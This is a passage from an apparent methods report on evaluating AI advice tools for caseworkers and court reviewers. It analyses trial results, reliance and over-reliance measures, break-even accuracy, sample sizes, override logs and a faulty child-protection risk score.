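Random assignment helps prevent the keenest or most experienced staff from ending up in the same group. Gosciak and colleagues gave 31 caseworkers no chatbot suggestions and spread 94 across the ten accuracy levels. They put 51 of the 94 in the three highest levels because they wanted many caseworkers to experience a good chatbot. The other seven levels had between five and eight people each.

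The court experiment shows how to make the recommendations and their citations the only planned difference between groups. All 66 students attended the same 80-minute training session, designed with a court attorney who specialises in these reviews. The two groups then went to separate rooms, without knowing what the other group would see. Both had the same files, the same checklist and a limit of ten minutes per case.

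Test conditions can be the same for every participant and still differ from those on the job. The students had the checklist, which court staff don't have, and more than twice as much time per file. The Los Angeles caseworkers had less help than usual, since the researchers asked them not to use Google, chatbots or other outside tools. In the accompanying survey, 45% said they used Google more than once a day to answer clients' questions, and 37% said they consulted policy manuals at least weekly.

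The ban almost certainly lowered H, but it may also have lowered T, because a caseworker with a manual can check a doubtful suggestion. So the ban didn't necessarily inflate the gain. An evaluator who lets both groups use their normal resources should record how often each group uses them.

Halfway through, the survey had a hidden attention check that told participants to pick an answer they would normally reject, and 37% failed it. Evaluators often exclude such participants, but Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main analysis, reasoning that caseworkers also have competing demands on their attention at work. Excluding them barely changes the results. The gains for low-, medium- and high-accuracy chatbots were 8, 24 and 27 points with everyone included, and 9, 26 and 26 points without those who failed the check.

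Keeping the caseworkers who failed the attention check was also safer because the suggestions may have affected who passed. Of the 31 caseworkers without suggestions, 23 passed, compared with 56 of the 94 who saw suggestions. Chance could explain that gap, but if the suggestions made people read less carefully, dropping those who failed would remove some of the tool's effect from the results. An evaluator who wants to exclude inattentive participants should check their attention before showing any advice.

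### What happened as the chatbot became more accurate

The table groups the ten accuracy levels as the researchers did. The average chatbot accuracy in each group is calculated from the number of caseworkers at each level.

| Suggestions | Caseworkers | Average chatbot accuracy (A) | Caseworker accuracy | Gain in points (T − H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | – | 49% | – |
| Low accuracy (53–73%) | 26 | 63% | 57% | +8 |
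| Medium accuracy (80–93%) | 17 | 87% | 73% | +24 |
| High accuracy (96–100%) | 51 | 98% | 76% | +27 |

All three gains are statistically significant. The average gain across everyone who saw suggestions was 21 points, but it depends on how many people the researchers put at each level. With equal numbers at all ten levels, it would have been about 19 points. An agency should look at the row closest to its own tool's accuracy. The chatbot that inspired the experiment, built by the public-benefit company Nava, answered 85% of the test questions correctly, which puts it in the medium group.

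Caseworkers did worse than the chatbot in every group, and the gap widened from 6 points to 14 and then 22. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". Caseworker accuracy began to lag when the chatbot was about 80% accurate, and the gap became pronounced above 90%. On the hardest questions, caseworkers with a perfect chatbot scored only 65%.

The evidence for the widening gap is good, but the evidence that caseworker accuracy levels off is weaker. Caseworker accuracy rose by 3 points between the medium and high groups, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −4 to +10 based on the published standard errors. A straight line fits the data slightly better than the three groups do. On that line, each extra point of chatbot accuracy, up to 100%, raises caseworker accuracy by 0.57 points.

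If caseworkers' accuracy really plateaus, an agency would gain almost nothing by paying to improve a chatbot from 93% to 98% accuracy until staff use it better. If their accuracy instead rises in a straight line with the chatbot's, the same improvement would give clients about three more correct answers per hundred, which might well be worth the money.

Caseworkers guessed on average that 76% of their chatbot's suggestions were correct, but their guesses were almost uncorrelated with its actual accuracy (r = 0.04). With about 90 people answering, the true correlation could be as high as 0.24, which is still weak, so a staff survey is a poor substitute for measuring A.

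The median time per question was about the same with suggestions (37 seconds) as without (38 seconds). A real chatbot might save less time, because caseworkers would have to type their questions and rephrase them after useless replies, which they didn't have to do in the experiment. Or it might save more, because caseworkers without a chatbot might spend ten minutes searching a manual, which the experiment didn't allow.

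Multiple choice makes the task easier by supplying answer options, which clients don't do. When the researchers removed the options from the 89 questions, the accuracy of Nava's chatbot fell from 85% to 76%, often because its answers focused on irrelevant details. Nobody tested caseworkers on the open-ended versions, so the effect on T is unknown. A vague reply may also help a caseworker more when she can match it to one of four options.

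### Why "40%" does not mean 40 points

*Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, a summary of the wider project by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, states that the chatbot improves caseworker accuracy "by an average of 40%". It cites the same trial of 125 caseworkers but doesn't give their baseline accuracy. *Helping the Helpers*, Digital Government Hub's library entry for the report, repeats the figure, also without a baseline.

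The 40% figure fits the published results only as a relative increase. Accuracy rose by 21 percentage points from 49%, and 21/49 is 43%, or roughly 40%. A gain of 40 percentage points would have taken caseworkers to 89%, well above the 76% they reached with the most accurate chatbots. The figure also averages over simulated chatbots, some of them wrong nearly half the time, so it doesn't measure Nava's product.

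Relative figures can make the same result look large or small. In the court experiment, average accuracy rose from 88.4% to 93.7%. A vendor can correctly describe this as a gain of 5.3 percentage points, a relative improvement of 6.0%, or a 46% cut in errors, and can choose whichever sounds best. Evaluators should publish H and T so that readers can calculate the other figures.

### Results on real court files

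With the Default Assistant, students were more accurate and spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. The table gives the results by requirement, with accuracy as the share of 204 reviews that matched the reference answer. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes. The last column is the researchers' ratio comparing the gain with the tool's lead over unassisted students.

| Requirement | H | A | T | Fewer errors | Less time | Amplification |
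|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, within the time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% | 47%* | 34%* | 1.17 |
| Charge-off balance | 86% | 94% | 95% | 62%* | 30%* | 1.06 |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 48%* | 31%* | 1.88 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 44% | 18% | 1.38 |
| Agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 60% | 7% | 3.00 |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 57% | 30%* | 2.00 |
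| Request consistent with the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 5% | 24%* | 0.17 |

To check four of the requirements, a reviewer has to search many pages for particular facts: the date of last payment, the charge-off balance, the debtor's address and the sworn declaration. Accuracy clearly improved on the first three. On the sworn declaration, unassisted students already scored 97%, which left little room for improvement. The tool probably helps with such searches because checking a quoted date against the page is quicker than finding the date. Accuracy barely improved on whether the amounts requested matched the original complaint, which reviewers can check by looking in one place.

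Averaged over the seven requirements, T was about one point above A, but Worledge and colleagues did not find this difference statistically significant. In Los Angeles, T was well below A. The results may differ because the court reviewers could check the cited pages, while the caseworkers had neither citations nor a manual. But the experiments also differed in their participants, subject and difficulty, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of citations.

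Most of the improvement came from students wrongly rejecting fewer files. For the date of last payment, the published rates imply that unassisted students wrongly rejected about 42 of the 204 files and missed 3 defects, while assisted students wrongly rejected about 23 and missed 1.

This complicates the case for using the tool in court, because the court's own mistake is failing to reject defective requests. In a random sample of 92 default-judgment requests, it had rejected none on these grounds, although 6 had major defects. Reducing unnecessary rejections therefore won't help much there. The tool might still help by drawing attention to defects that hurried staff overlook, but the experiment contained too few defective files to show how often it would.

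I would also treat the paper's stated certainty with some caution. Sixty-six students reviewing 12 cases each would have produced 792 reviews, or 396 per arm if the groups were equal, but the analysis uses 204 per arm and the paper doesn't explain the difference. It also doesn't mention adjusting for students who made several reviews each. One careless student can make errors in many reviews, so 204 reviews from about 33 people carry less information than 204 from different people. The gain is probably real, given a p-value of 0.0001, but the margin of error is likely to be wider than the test implies.

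### Amplification and its weakness

The last column of the table is the *amplification* ratio:

amplification = (T − H) / |A − H|

When the AI is more accurate than unassisted staff, the ratio measures how much of that gap staff close by using it. A ratio of 0 means that T equals H, so the tool made no difference to accuracy. A ratio of 1 means that assisted staff are as accurate as the AI, and a ratio above 1 means that they are more accurate. The ratios for the three groups in Los Angeles were 0.57, 0.64 and 0.56, so the caseworkers closed a little over half of the gap between their unassisted accuracy and each chatbot's.

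The ratio becomes unstable when A and H are close, because it then divides by a very small number. The highest value in the court experiment, 3.00, was for the agreement requirement, where the AI's lead was only one percentage point. Compared with unassisted students, assisted students got about 6 more reviews right and the AI got about 2 more right. If the AI had been correct on one more file, the ratio would have dropped to 2. With one fewer it would have been 6, and with two fewer it would have been undefined because the denominator would be zero.

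The charge-off balance has an amplification ratio of only 1.06, although the students gained nine points on it, three times their gain on the agreement requirement. Anyone who ranked the requirements by this ratio would put the agreement requirement first and conclude that the tool works best where it had the least to add.

The absolute value in the formula causes a different problem, because the ratio can be the same whether assisted staff do worse or better than the AI alone. Suppose unassisted staff get 80% right, the AI gets 90% and assisted staff get 85%. The ratio is 5/10, or 0.5, and staff would have done better by accepting everything the AI recommended. If unassisted staff get 90% right, the AI gets 80% and assisted staff get 95%, the ratio is again 0.5, but assisted staff have done better than both unassisted staff and the AI alone. An evaluator can avoid both problems by reporting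 T − H and T − A separately, each with a confidence interval.

### How many caseworkers to test

The number of caseworkers needed depends on how much they differ from one another and on the smallest gain worth detecting. In the Los Angeles experiment, individual scores had a standard deviation of about 14 points within each group. For a comparison of two equal groups, the usual formula is

people per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / gain)²

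The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance test, and the 0.84 to 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real. With a standard deviation of 14 points, an evaluator needs about 48 people per arm to detect an 8-point gain and about 123 to detect a 5-point gain. Detecting the 3-point difference between the medium and high groups in Los Angeles would take over 340 per arm, so groups of 17 and 51 people were too small to show whether there is a plateau.

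Gosciak and colleagues chose their sample size by simulating the experiment 500 times under each scenario. Assuming an average gain of 10 points, they concluded that they needed 120 participants in total. That was enough to compare everyone who saw suggestions with everyone who didn't, but comparing a single five-person arm with the 31 unassisted caseworkers gives 80% power only for gains of about 19 points or more. Evaluators who want to vary the accuracy of advice should probably test three or four levels with enough caseworkers at each, rather than ten levels with only a few at each.

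The formula gives the number of caseworkers needed, and asking each one more questions only partly makes up for having fewer of them. Some of the 14-point spread in scores is luck, because a caseworker who knows half the rules won't score exactly 50% on every set of 45 questions. If the questions are equally hard, cutting the test to 15 questions would raise the number of caseworkers needed to detect an 8-point gain from 48 per arm to about 75. Doubling the test to 90 questions would lower the number only to about 41, and tired caseworkers might answer the later questions badly.

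The standard deviation should come from a pilot with similar staff and cases. The court experiment detected a gain of about 5 points with around 33 people per arm. It would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gain that size if individual scores had a standard deviation of about 7 points, which is plausible for students who had just received the same training and mostly scored around 90%.

Few agencies can spare 246 caseworkers to look for a 5-point gain. A smaller agency can test every caseworker both with and without recommendations, as the Colorado unemployment study did with its eight adjudicators. Each person answers half the questions each way, so differences between people largely cancel out. If each person answers 45 questions and the tool helps everyone equally, about 70 people in total would be enough to detect the same gain. The evaluator should randomise which half comes first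 and use different questions in each, because a caseworker who learns a rule from the AI in the first half will still know it in the second.

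## Measuring when caseworkers follow good and bad advice

The augmentation gain shows whether an agency's caseworkers do better with the recommendations, but not whether they would gain more from a better tool or from using the current one better. To find that out, an evaluator has to score the cases with correct advice separately from the cases with incorrect advice.

Let c be caseworkers' accuracy when the advice is correct, and w their accuracy when it is wrong. All advice is one or the other, so

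T = A × c + (1 − A) × w

The earlier yes-or-no formula is a special case of this identity, although c there stood for the share of wrong advice that caseworkers override. The identity also works with four or five possible answers, because w includes an override only if the caseworker ends up with the right answer.

Across all the questions in the Los Angeles experiment, c was 79% and w was 18.5%. With these values and the average chatbot accuracies of the low, medium and high groups, the identity predicts caseworker accuracies of 56%, 71% and 77%, close to the actual 57%, 73% and 76%. Some agreement is guaranteed because c and w come from the same data, but two fixed numbers would probably not fit all three groups this well if caseworkers had treated good and bad chatbots very differently.

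The identity also helps explain why caseworkers fell further behind the chatbot as it improved. When the chatbot is 63% accurate, caseworkers waste about 13 right suggestions in every 100 questions but correct about 7 wrong ones, which leaves them 6 or 7 points behind it. When it is 98% accurate, they waste about 21 right suggestions and have only 2 wrong ones to correct. The gap triples even though caseworkers are no more sceptical. Gosciak and colleagues believe that the gap stems from a lack of trust. That may be why c is only 79%, but the gap can widen without any further loss of trust.

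An agency can use the same numbers to compare ways of improving T. With a tool that is 85% accurate, each extra point of A adds 0.6 points to T, each extra point of c adds 0.85, and each extra point of w adds 0.15. A one-point gain in how often staff accept right answers (c) would therefore raise T nearly six times as much as a one-point gain in how often they catch errors (w). But training that makes staff accept more advice of every kind will raise c and lower w.

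### How accurate the advice has to be

Setting T equal to H and solving for A gives the *break-even accuracy*, the advice accuracy at which assisted caseworkers do exactly as well as unassisted ones:

break-even accuracy = (H − w) / (c − w)

Caseworkers would be more accurate without the tool if its recommendations were right less often than a break-even rate. That rate is the drop in caseworkers' accuracy caused by a wrong recommendation, divided by the difference between their accuracy with a right recommendation and with a wrong one.

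The Los Angeles data allow this calculation for the 35 questions on which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion. The researchers sorted these questions by how well unassisted caseworkers answered them. The last column is this report's calculation, which applies the formula to the researchers' percentages.

| Questions | Number | H | c | w | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
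| Medium | 11 | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard | 20 | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| All | 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

On easy questions, a right suggestion raised accuracy by 10 points and a wrong one lowered it by 45, so it took more than four right suggestions to make up for one wrong one. On hard questions, a right suggestion raised accuracy by 45 points and a wrong one lowered it by only 9, because caseworkers got few of these questions right without help. On questions whose answer depends on the client's circumstances, such as the one about transport to a medical appointment, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy from 33% without assistance to 7%.

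A test with many hard questions can therefore favour a tool that would lower caseworkers' accuracy in an ordinary office. Suppose a chatbot is 75% accurate at every level of difficulty. Based on the percentages in the table, it would lower caseworkers' accuracy by about 4 points on easy questions and raise it by 11 on medium ones and 32 on hard ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, caseworkers would gain 13 points. In an office where 90% of questions are easy, 5% are medium and 5% are hard, they would lose about one point. Real chatbots probably make fewer mistakes on easy questions, so an evaluator needs to measure A separately for each level of difficulty and then weight the results by how common each level is in the office.

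The 81% figure is uncertain because it comes from only four questions. Sorting the questions after the test also exaggerates the difference between easy and hard questions. Each question had only about 20 answers from unassisted caseworkers, so some questions will have been classed as easy because those caseworkers guessed luckily. If the true H on easy questions were 70%, break-even would be 72%. If the true H on hard questions were five points higher than measured, break-even there would rise from 17% to 26%. Counting only the caseworkers who passed the attention check gives 86%, 55% and 16%, so inattention doesn't explain the pattern.

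Fatigue may also have affected the figures. Unassisted accuracy fell by about 0.3 points with each question while assisted accuracy rose slightly, so the estimated benefit of the suggestions grew from about 13 points at the start of the test to about 30 at the end. If the unassisted caseworkers were getting tired, a rested caseworker's H would be higher than in the table, and the chatbot would need to be more accurate to break even.

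The calculation also assumes that c and w don't depend on A. Caseworkers who notice that a tool is often wrong might check it more, which could raise w, or ignore it more, which could lower c. The experiment gives some support to this assumption. After the researchers accounted for difficulty and for whether each suggestion was right, the chatbot's overall accuracy had almost no relationship with caseworkers' answers. But the margin of error allows for a change of roughly nine points between the worst chatbot and the best, and caseworkers agreed slightly less often with the worst chatbots.

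Caseworkers took the test in one sitting, whereas staff who use a tool for months and hear about its mistakes may well adjust. A new model may also make mistakes that are harder to spot. The 17% figure for hard questions is an extrapolation, because no caseworker saw a chatbot that bad.

### Asking for an answer before showing the advice

The two main ways to observe reliance are to compare separate groups, as the Los Angeles researchers did, or to ask each person for an answer, show them the advice, and let them revise their answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 used the second method. Four showed the advice along with the task, and some studies did both.

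Data from separate groups are enough to calculate H, c, w and the break-even accuracy, but not to identify which individual answers the advice changed. On the easy questions, 75% of answers were right without assistance and 30% were right after a wrong suggestion. At least 45 in every 100 answers given after a wrong suggestion must therefore have been cases of over-reliance, where the caseworker would have been right alone. The number could be as high as 70 if wrong suggestions also led some caseworkers to right answers they would otherwise have missed. That seems unlikely to have happened often, but it is consistent with the percentages.

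Recording a caseworker's answer before she sees the advice largely removes this uncertainty. If she chooses "deductible" and then changes her answer after seeing a different suggestion, the evaluator can see what her original answer was. The evaluator can also tell when her agreement wasn't due to the tool, because she had already chosen the same answer.

However, asking for a first answer may change what people do next. Someone who has committed to an answer may defend it, or may have thought harder about the case. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before accepting advice, among the techniques that studies have found to improve reliance. An evaluator who asks for first answers may be applying a version of that technique by accident, so the results could be better than in an office where caseworkers see the recommendation from the start.

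Evidence is mixed on whether it matters if people answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. Fogliato and colleagues had online participants predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction with the question, while others made their own prediction first and revised it after seeing the AI's. The researchers found no clear differences between the two groups in accuracy or in the rates of each type of error. Caseworkers answering questions about their own field might react differently, since they have more knowledge to draw on for their first answer.

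An agency with enough staff can add a third group to test whether asking caseworkers for a first answer changes their final one. One group works without advice, the second sees the advice immediately, and the third answers before seeing it and can then revise. Any difference between the second and third groups comes from asking for the first answer. The unassisted group should also have a chance to revise, because people sometimes correct their own mistakes on a second look, and the evaluator would otherwise credit those corrections to the AI.

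### Agreement, switching and relative reliance

An invented example shows what the usual measures capture. Two offices each decide the same 100 yes-or-no cases. In both offices, caseworkers' first answers are right in 70 cases and the advice is right in 80. The last two columns show how many final decisions match the advice.

| First answer | Advice | Cases | Final decisions matching advice, North office | Final decisions matching advice, South office |
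|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 | 7 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | 100 | 85 | 85 |

The next table uses the definitions from *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of how people's views of their own competence affect their reliance on AI. Schemmer and colleagues introduced the two relative measures in 2023, and 10 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review use them.

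| Measure | Formula | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | final decisions matching the advice / all decisions | 85/100 = 85% | 85/100 = 85% |
| Switch rate | switches to the advice / initial disagreements | 15/30 = 50% | 15/30 = 50% |
| Relative AI reliance | switches to right advice / wrong first answers followed by right advice | 12/20 = 60% | 7/20 = 35% |
| Relative self-reliance | right first answers kept / right first answers followed by wrong advice | 7/10 = 70% | 2/10 = 20% |
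| Assisted accuracy (T) | right final decisions / all decisions | 79% | 69% |

Both offices have an agreement rate of 85% and the same switch rate, yet the advice raised accuracy by nine points in the North office and lowered it by one in the South. Neither rate shows whether the advice helped. Caseworkers who ignored the tool completely would still agree with it 70% of the time, because that share of first answers already matched the advice. Override rates in a live service don't show whether advice helps either.

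The relative measures show the difference because they use only disagreements and separate right advice from wrong, but this leaves few cases for each measure. The North office's relative self-reliance is based on ten decisions, so one more mistake would lower it from 70% to 60%. An evaluator should report the counts along with the percentages.

Published rates of "over-reliance" need similarly careful reading. Raees and Papangelis describe a traditional definition that counts every acceptance of wrong advice, including cases the person had already got wrong before seeing the advice. By that definition, North office caseworkers over-relied in 13 of the 20 cases with wrong advice, or 65%. Only 3 of those 13 had a right first answer, so the advice caused an error in 15% of the 20 cases. The traditional rate is useful for judging whether staff catch the AI's errors, but it greatly overstates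 how many errors the AI caused.

*Signal-detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how well people distinguish a signal from noise, offers another way to summarise the disagreements. Let h be the share of right advice that caseworkers switch to, and m the share of wrong advice that they switch to. Then

sensitivity = z(h) − z(m)

bias = −½ × [z(h) + z(m)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. *Sensitivity* measures how well people tell right advice from wrong. *Bias* measures their general readiness to switch, and a positive value means they are reluctant. The North office, with h at 60% and m at 30%, has a sensitivity of 0.78 and a bias of 0.14. The South office, with h at 35% and m at 80%, has a sensitivity of −1.23 and a bias of −0.23. Its negative sensitivity means that its caseworkers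 switched more often when the advice was wrong than when it was right, which could happen if the AI's mistakes matched common misconceptions about the rules.

If caseworkers tossed a coin at each disagreement to decide whether to switch, sensitivity would be zero, but accuracy would still rise from 70% to an average of 75%, because the advice is right in 20 of the 30 disagreements. A positive augmentation gain therefore doesn't show that caseworkers can recognise bad advice. A large gap between c and w doesn't show this either, because caseworkers who accepted every recommendation would have a c of 100% and a w of 0%.

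The formulas fail when h or m is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. A common remedy is to add half a case to each count and one case to each total. But with only ten or twenty disagreements per office, this adjustment can noticeably change the result.

### Following too often, or following in the wrong cases

In this example, a caseworker who can't tell good advice from bad should follow the AI whenever they disagree, because it is right twice as often as she is in those cases. She would then get 80 cases right. But an evaluator scoring her with hindsight would record ten cases of over-reliance and might recommend that she trust the tool less, which would make her decisions worse.

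Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definitions of reliance because they lead to contradictory conclusions. When people with AI do worse than the AI alone, researchers infer that people should rely on it more, yet the same researchers often trace most of the losses to people accepting wrong advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues therefore separate how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it.

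Their *reliance level* is the probability that a person follows the AI when it disagrees with the person's own answer. It is 50% in both offices. They compare this with the reliance level of an ideal decision-maker, who sees the same case and both answers, and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right.

Suppose this ideal decision-maker could always tell which answer was right. She would follow the AI in 20 of the 30 disagreements and get 90 cases right, missing only the ten where both answers were wrong. If she could follow the AI only 15 times, as the offices did, she would follow only correct recommendations and keep the ten correct first answers. But she would have to reject five other correct recommendations, so she would get 85 cases right.

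| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible result | 90 | 90 |
| Best possible result at the office's reliance level | 85 | 85 |
| Actual result | 79 | 69 |
| Cases lost by following too rarely | 5 | 5 |
| Cases lost by following in the wrong cases | 6 | 16 |

Guo and colleagues call the first kind *reliance loss* and the second *discrimination loss*. They divide each loss by the number of cases the ideal decision-maker gains over the better of the person alone and the AI alone, which is 90 − 80 = 10. The North office's losses are then 0.5 and 0.6, and the South's are 0.5 and 1.6. If staff accepted every recommendation, both offices would get 80 cases right. The South office would gain 11 cases, because its caseworkers would no longer reject mostly right advice and accept mostly wrong advice. The North office would gain only one, and to gain much more it would need caseworkers who were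 better at choosing which recommendations to accept.

The split depends on how much an ideal decision-maker could know. Nobody reading a file can always tell which answer is right, so a benchmark of 90 counts some discrimination loss that nobody could fix. If the files contained no clues, the best policy would be to accept every recommendation, and the result would be 80. Guo and colleagues used a hindsight benchmark, like the 90 here, as an upper bound in their main analyses. They then checked their conclusions with a more cautious estimate, which groups similar cases and finds the best choice for each group.

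A reanalysis applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the US law-school admission test with help from an AI of similar ability. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations didn't improve results because they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but showed that this hurt their performance very little, so advising them to be more sceptical in general would have achieved almost nothing. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions.

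The method can also show when people in an experiment have little to add to the AI's predictions. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much more accurate than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from consulting their answers. An agency that found this in its own test would have little reason to expect its staff to outperform the tool, however well it trained them.

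The Los Angeles evidence also suggests that caseworkers had trouble telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Gosciak and colleagues concluded that agreement depended mainly on a caseworker's general tendency to accept suggestions, not on this ability. For each extra percentage point in a caseworker's agreement rate so far, the chance of accepting the next suggestion rose by about 0.7 percentage points. Because caseworkers didn't answer before seeing the suggestions, the researchers couldn't separate those who deferred to the chatbot from those who already agreed with it.

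### Refinements in newer studies

Experiments increasingly report results for right and wrong advice separately, which can reveal differences that a combined score hides. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether explanations help people rely on AI appropriately, meaning that they follow it when it is right and correct it when it is wrong. Explanations raised the combined score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.515). The paper warns against taking the improvement in the combined score as evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

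Asking people how much they rely on a tool is a weak substitute for observing them, though it is easier. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' self-reported reliance and how often they agreed with the AI, so self-reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in agreement. Even a perfect correlation would not have shown whether participants agreed with the AI in the cases where it was correct. Raees and Papangelis note that someone may express great trust in a system just because it tends to share their opinions.

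Little of this research involves people like caseworkers. In 20 of the 22 studies in their review, the participants were lay people or online workers, and many of the tasks had nothing to do with their expertise. The measures should carry over to a benefits office, but typical values may not, so an agency shouldn't treat a published relative self-reliance of, say, 60% as a target for its own staff.

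Morrison and colleagues, whose work the review describes, extended the relative measures to tools that explain their advice, covering cases where the advice is right but the explanation is wrong, or the reverse. A chatbot might correctly say that a client can deduct her transport costs but cite a rule that applies only to people with disabilities. A caseworker who checks the rule and sees that it doesn't fit may reject the correct answer. The usual measures would count this as under-reliance, although the fault lies with the explanation. Evaluators should therefore score the recommendation and its explanation separately.

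## What override records show in a live service

To measure reliance, an evaluator needs the right answer for every case, which an agency has in a test but seldom in daily work. A live service does log what the tool recommended and what the caseworker decided. An evaluator can use that log to calculate the *override rate*, the share of recommendations that caseworkers don't follow. Like the agreement rate in the North and South offices, the override rate doesn't show whether clients got better decisions.

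Suppose two offices, East and West, each receive 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 900 are right. Each office overrides 100 recommendations. East's caseworkers are good at spotting errors, while West's do no better than if they picked cases at random.

| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 880 | 810 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 80 | 10 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 20 | 90 |
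| Wrong recommendations followed | 20 | 90 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Correct decisions | 96% | 82% |

If both offices had accepted everything, both would have been right 90% of the time. East's overrides added six points to that and West's took away eight. For yes-or-no decisions,

T − A = (wrong recommendations overridden − right recommendations overridden) / all recommendations

so overrides raise accuracy above the tool's own only if more than half of them correct an error. A target of halving the override rate would help West, which would rise to 86% if it went on overriding at random. It would hurt East, which would fall to 93% if its overrides stayed as good as before.

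The formula also implies that, to find out whether overrides do more good than harm, an agency needs the right answers only for the cases that caseworkers overrode. A random sample of 20 overrides from each office would almost certainly be enough to tell East from West. The agency would need a larger sample if helpful and harmful overrides were closer in number. If 55% of an office's overrides corrected errors, for example, it would have to check nearly 800 to be reasonably sure of distinguishing that from 50%.

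This check compares the staff with the tool. It can't show whether the tool helps the staff, because the log contains no decisions that caseworkers made without advice. To estimate T or A itself, the agency would also have to check some of the accepted recommendations.

### What to log

The log should record the recommendation as the caseworker saw it at the moment of the decision, along with the version of the tool and any threshold or label on the screen. Recalculating the recommendation later may give a different result. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-protection hotline where a fault had distorted some of the displayed scores. They had the displayed scores for the months when the tool was in use, but couldn't work out what the faulty system would have shown for earlier calls.

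If caseworkers can correct the tool's inputs and run it again, the log should keep every version. Swedish employment caseworkers can do this. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) reports that when jobseekers scored at registration were scored again at the first meeting, the recommendation changed in 5% of cases. A log with only the last version would show such a case as agreement, even if the caseworker had just changed the recommendation by correcting the inputs.

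*The caseworker's prior judgement*, where the procedure allows for one, separates caseworkers whom the recommendation persuaded from those who already agreed with it. *The final decision* had no field in the Swedish database, so Rambjer had to infer most decisions from whether the jobseeker started a programme within three months. A jobseeker who waited four months for an approved place could therefore appear in the data as having been left to look for work alone.

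*The reason for the decision* helps explain overrides that look like mistakes. *The later outcome* should come from a source that doesn't depend on caseworkers remembering to update it. When the Swedish agency checked its files by hand, 20% to 25% of them mentioned a job or a course of study that was missing from its register. Rambjer used payroll tax records instead.

The log should also mark cases where the tool produced nothing, because staff had no output to follow or override. At the hotline, 7.5% of referrals had no score.

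### A fault in a hotline's risk scores

The hotline belongs to Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its call workers decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, calculated from administrative records, that predicts whether the child will be placed in care or reported again. During the study period, cases that scored 18 or more for placement in care were labeled "mandatory". Workers could decline to investigate these cases only with a supervisor's approval.

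For some time after the launch, database queries wrongly returned zeros for parts of a family's history. Most displayed scores were still correct or nearly so, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the score each call should have had, then compared calls with similar displayed scores but different correct ones. If workers had relied only on the displayed scores, they would have investigated these calls at the same rate.

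The researchers left out calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation. The remaining 11,802 referrals were from 2015 to 2017, both before and after the tool came into use.

| What the worker saw | What the score should have been | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label | All such calls, right or wrong | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label | Too low for the label | 57% |
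| Score of 11 to 15 | Higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | The same or lower | About 30% |

Workers overrode 34% of all mandatory labels but 43% of the mistaken ones. They were better at handling scores that were too low. Among calls that should have had the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share whatever the screen showed, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low. When the score was too high, they investigated about as often as if it had been correct, except at the top of the scale.

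The caseworkers also took the tool into account. They still investigated about 45% of all calls after the launch, but the share they investigated among calls that warranted the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%.

There is some evidence that the overrides were good decisions. When workers investigated calls with an understated score of 11 to 15, the social worker who visited the family opened a case more than half the time, compared with 15% of the time for other calls with displayed scores in that range.

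Workers may have made the right decisions without suspecting the tool, so the study doesn't quite show that they could tell when the score was wrong. A worker who hears a caller describe something alarming will send an investigator whatever the score, and such calls probably tend to come from families whose correct score is high. Workers could also look up a family's history in the county's data system, which still held the correct records. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access mattered a great deal, as did the workers' experience of screening calls before the tool existed. A new recruit who asks a chatbot about a rule she has never read would have neither advantage.

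The correct score is only a better prediction, so a decision that matched it could still be wrong. Some mismatches arose because the facts changed later, for example when the county identified a different suspected perpetrator. The fault replaced a family's history with zeros, so the affected families weren't a random sample but only those with a history.

The rate of over-reliance can't be calculated from this study. Workers investigated 57% of the calls with a mistaken mandatory label, but nobody knows how many of those they would have investigated without a label. A trial that deliberately showed some workers wrong scores would answer the question, but De-Arteaga and colleagues consider it unethical, which is why an accidental fault is valuable.

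### Bail judges and the missing outcomes

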